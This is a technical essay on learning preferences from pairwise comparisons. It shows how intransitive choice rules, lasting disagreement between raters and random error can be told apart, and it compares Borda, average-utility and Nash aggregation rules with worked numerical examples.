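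It works only if the dealer knows the threshold and the buyer judges each offer in isolation. Few people face such a dealer, but many use websites that control which options they see and in what order. As we saw with Tversky's gambles, the order of comparisons can determine which option a person chooses, so a learner that follows the rule exactly may in effect determine the choice.

Another argument is that choices don't always reveal what people want. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that observes someone eating crisps whenever they are available, but the person may prefer healthier food and eat the crisps out of habit. A threshold could also be a habit, and some people might want to drop it once they saw the cycle it caused.

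One reason to respect the rule is that the buyer's choices are deliberate and, as Tversky argued, not necessarily irrational. The learner also has no neutral way to override the rule, because each way of removing the cycle puts a different kettle first. And if a learner may discount choices as habits, it can discount any choice that conflicts with its conclusions.

The better policy depends on what the learner is for. If it only has to predict choices, it should keep the rule, because the rule determines them. If it gives advice, it should show the buyer the cycle and ask about the trade-off, since the buyer has a reason to reconsider and the learner can't predict which choice they would change. The buyer's stated values may also be rough guesses, so the learner should check them against a few real choices.

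### Disagreement: keep people apart, then choose a rule

When raters have different rankings, the learner has to record who made each comparison so that it can fit separate scores for each person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to do this when each person has made only a few comparisons. One is to build every person's scores from the same few components, such as brevity and caution, and learn only the weight each person gives to each one.

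The learner can also sort raters into groups and fit a separate set of scores for each group. Developers can group raters by demographics or by their answers. Grouping by answers is safer, because raters of the same age or nationality can still disagree.

If everyone can have their own answer, the learner can stop there. Otherwise, somebody has to choose an aggregation rule. *Aggregation* describes a working example, Community Notes, in which users of a social network rate notes that others have added to posts. The system estimates how generous each rater is and how far raters and notes share a political leaning. It then publishes notes that score well after allowing for both, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. This rule is a choice about fairness that anyone can examine and criticise.

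Three other rules give very different results for Condorcet's voters. Suppose the three friends rate the restaurants from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Paul | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average** | 4.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

B has the highest average utility. But if Nora gave B a 1 instead of a 9, its average would fall to 3.7 and A would win, although none of the friends' comparisons would change. Using this rule requires measuring how strongly people feel and assuming that one friend's 10 means as much as another's.

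The Borda score needs only the comparisons. Each restaurant wins half of them, so all three tie.

The third rule treats the choice as a game between two players. Each names a restaurant, and a player's payoff is the share of friends who prefer their restaurant to the opponent's. Whichever restaurant a player names, the opponent can name another that two of the three friends prefer. A player who names each restaurant with probability one third gets an average payoff of one half, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

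Nash learning from human feedback, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to language models. A network first estimates the share of raters who prefer one answer to another. Training then makes each of two competing language models more likely to produce answers that beat the other's. A penalty usually keeps them close to the original model.

The Nash and Borda rules can conflict sharply. In the earlier population where 40% rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B, the Borda score puts B first. The Nash equilibrium gives A a probability of 50%, C 30% and B 20%. B has the lowest probability because each answer's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two, and the margin between A and C is the smallest.

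Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical argument for the Nash rule, based on the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a rule achieves. They assume that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how decisively they choose and a utility difference of 1 gives odds of exp(η). For large η, the worst-case ratio is about η/2 under the Nash rule, and no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. Under the Borda rule, it is at least about η. These worst-case ratios don't describe typical results. For the friends' original ratings, the ratio for the Nash rule is only 6.3/4.7, or about 1.4.

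Exact copies of an answer change Borda scores but not the total probability that the Nash rule gives that answer. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect the Nash rule's result.

The Nash rule doesn't necessarily protect minorities. Liu and colleagues present its mixing of answers as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they also prove that, without the penalty and leaving ties aside, it mixes answers only if no answer beats each of the others by majority. So if 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the model always gives A. When the friends are eating alone, choosing at random sends each to their favourite restaurant only a third of the time, whereas a learner that knows who is asking can send them there every time.

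### When the groups can be recovered

Developers often have data without rater identities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that developers can't learn average utility from such data. They also can't tell from it whether people really disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split evenly between A and B. In one, everybody answers at random. In another, half always choose A and half always choose B. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the question forces them to pick.

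Asking raters the same question again distinguishes lasting disagreement from chance. Suppose two different raters disagree 50% of the time, but a rater asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap, here 32 percentage points, comes entirely from lasting differences between people, provided each person's repeated answers are independent. Detecting people with no preference requires letting raters decline to choose.

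They turn this into a decision rule. If many people decline, the learner should ask for more information. If few decline but lasting disagreement is high, it should personalise. Otherwise it should treat the variation as noise. The rule worked in simulations with up to 64 repeated pairs of answers per question, but the simulated data came from the same model as the theory. Their proof gives a much more cautious figure of about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single answers for a 95% guarantee on one question under those conditions.

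To infer people's rankings, the learner must see how the same person answers different pairs, not just that people disagree about one pair. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, but not one, can be enough to work out how common each type of person is, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of an answer.

A small example shows why the second comparison helps. Suppose each rater judges two of the three pairs, chosen at random. Count an answer as +1 if it follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and as −1 otherwise. Let m be the average product of a rater's two answers. If a rater judged all three pairs, the sum of the answers would be 3 or −3 for a cycle and 1 or −1 for a ranking. Squaring the sums and averaging gives

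share of raters whose answers would form a cycle = (1 + 3m)/4.

For Condorcet's three groups, m is −1/3 and the share is zero. For people who each follow the cyclic rule but misapply it a third of the time, m is 1/9 and the share is one third. The learner can therefore tell these populations apart, even though their choice rates are identical and nobody has judged all three pairs.

Assigning individual raters to groups takes more answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to methods that infer hidden groups and train a separate model for each. These methods typically start with a guess, estimate how likely each rater is to belong to each group, refit the groups' scores and repeat. Suppose two groups are equally common, and on certain questions the first gives a particular answer 80% of the time and the second 20%. A rater who gives that answer to one of these questions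 has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group, and a rater who gives it to three has a 98% chance.

Adding groups always improves the fit to the training data, even if the extra groups capture only noise. The learner should therefore check whether they also improve its predictions for comparisons it has not seen.

### Six ways to choose wrongly

**Error treated as a rule.** A flexible function v can fit any set of answers, so with one noisy judgment per pair it learns cycles that aren't there. If the teacher makes mistakes 20% of the time, v will reproduce a cycle in 16% of triples. Singh and Davidov simulated this problem with 20 options and 30 comparisons per pair, using true preferences that combined a ranking with a few cycles. In one set of simulations, a fully flexible model got the direction of 8.1 of the 190 pairs wrong on average, while their method, which adds only the cycles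 that the data support, got 0.7 wrong. The simulations suited their method because there were few true cycles.

**Error treated as disagreement.** Suppose all raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, but each judges every pair once with an error rate of 0.2. About a third of them will record a different ranking. A learner that treats these records as personal tastes will give 20% of raters an answer other than A, although everybody likes A best and pooling the records would have given all of them A.

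**A rule treated as error.** Scores fitted to the kettle buyer's choices predict an even chance on pairs where the buyer always makes the same choice, and dismissing the choice of C over A as a slip leads to the wrong recommendation. The decision rule of Saravanan and colleagues would lead to this mistake with a population of such buyers. They all give the same answers each time, so there is no lasting disagreement, and the rule would classify the data as needing only noise removal. The rule checks each pair separately, so it can't detect a cycle.

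**A rule treated as disagreement.** A learner that fits groups with different rankings to the buyer's choices represents one person as several. Its best fit is three equally common groups of customers, one for each of Condorcet's rankings. This model predicts each choice only two thirds of the time, and adding more groups doesn't help, because no mixture of rankings can produce a stronger cycle. A shop that relied on it would think it had three kinds of customer, each with a different favourite kettle.

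**Disagreement treated as error.** Averaging a mixed population erases real differences, and more data only makes the estimate of the average more precise. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers discard even the size of the split and keep only the majority verdict on each pair. Even if the reward model preserves the split, training can remove it. Suppose 65% of raters prefer A to B and the language model starts out equally likely to give either. The reward for A is then 0.62 higher than the reward for B. The standard method multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.62β), where β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. With β = 1, the model gives A 65% of the time, but with β = 5, it gives A 96% of the time. Ge and colleagues proved that when answers share features, a single reward can even reverse unanimous preferences.

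**Disagreement treated as a rule.** A pairwise function fitted to the three friends' votes reproduces every majority, including the cycle, but describes none of the friends. It gives Nora a two-thirds probability of choosing A over B, although she always chooses A. A developer who then looks for the attribute that explains the cycle may find one by chance, even though none of the friends has cyclic preferences.

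### When all three causes are present

Real data may need all three corrections. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge every pair of three answers once, with an error rate of 0.1. Of these, 400 rank the answers A, B, C, 300 rank them B, C, A, and 200 rank them C, A, B. The other 100 follow a rule that leads them to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

On average, 66% will choose A over B, 74% B over C and 58% C over A. These rates add up to 198%, within the 200% limit for a mixture of rankings. A learner that starts with the pooled rates could therefore attribute them entirely to disagreement between people and miss the 100 who follow the rule.

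The learner could also start by looking for raters whose own answers form the cycle. It would find about 146, but only 73 of them would follow the rule. The other 73 have a ranking and made one mistake, so if the learner fitted a rule to all 146, half of its evidence would be errors.

The learner should therefore deal with each rater's errors first. If every rater judges each pair five times within a session and the learner keeps the majority answers, about 105 raters will show the cycle, and 97 of them will really follow the rule. The repeated questions need to be close together in time so that the learner doesn't mistake a change of mind for an error.

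The learner should next look for rules within each rater. It can vary the gaps between attributes to find out how the 105 compare options, and ask them about trade-offs if it has to advise them. It should also try other options with the remaining raters, because a threshold rule can happen to produce a ranking of these three answers. If the learner compared people before doing this, it might mistake two raters with the same rule but different thresholds for people with opposing values.

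The learner can compare raters with each other only after this. The true preferences of the whole population still form a majority cycle, with 70% preferring A to B, 80% B to C and 60% C to A. By now it is clear that this cycle comes mostly from disagreement, and that more data won't remove it. The choice of aggregation rule also matters, because A and B tie for first place on the Borda score, but the Nash equilibrium chooses A 50% of the time and B only 17%. Both methods can include the 100 people with a cyclic rule, since they use only pairwise preferences. Average utility would also require those people's answers about trade-offs.

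Five rounds take 15,000 judgments instead of 3,000. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a cheaper design, in which only a small sample of raters answers twice. If 18% of the repeated answers change, the error rate is 0.1. In this example, the learner could then work out that about 100 of the 1,000 raters follow the cyclic rule, because

0.729 × 100 + 0.081 × 900 = 146.

The learner would know how many there are, but not which of the 146 they are. The count is enough to estimate the population's preferences and apply the Borda or Nash rule. To give each rater a suitable answer, the learner would still have to ask them again.
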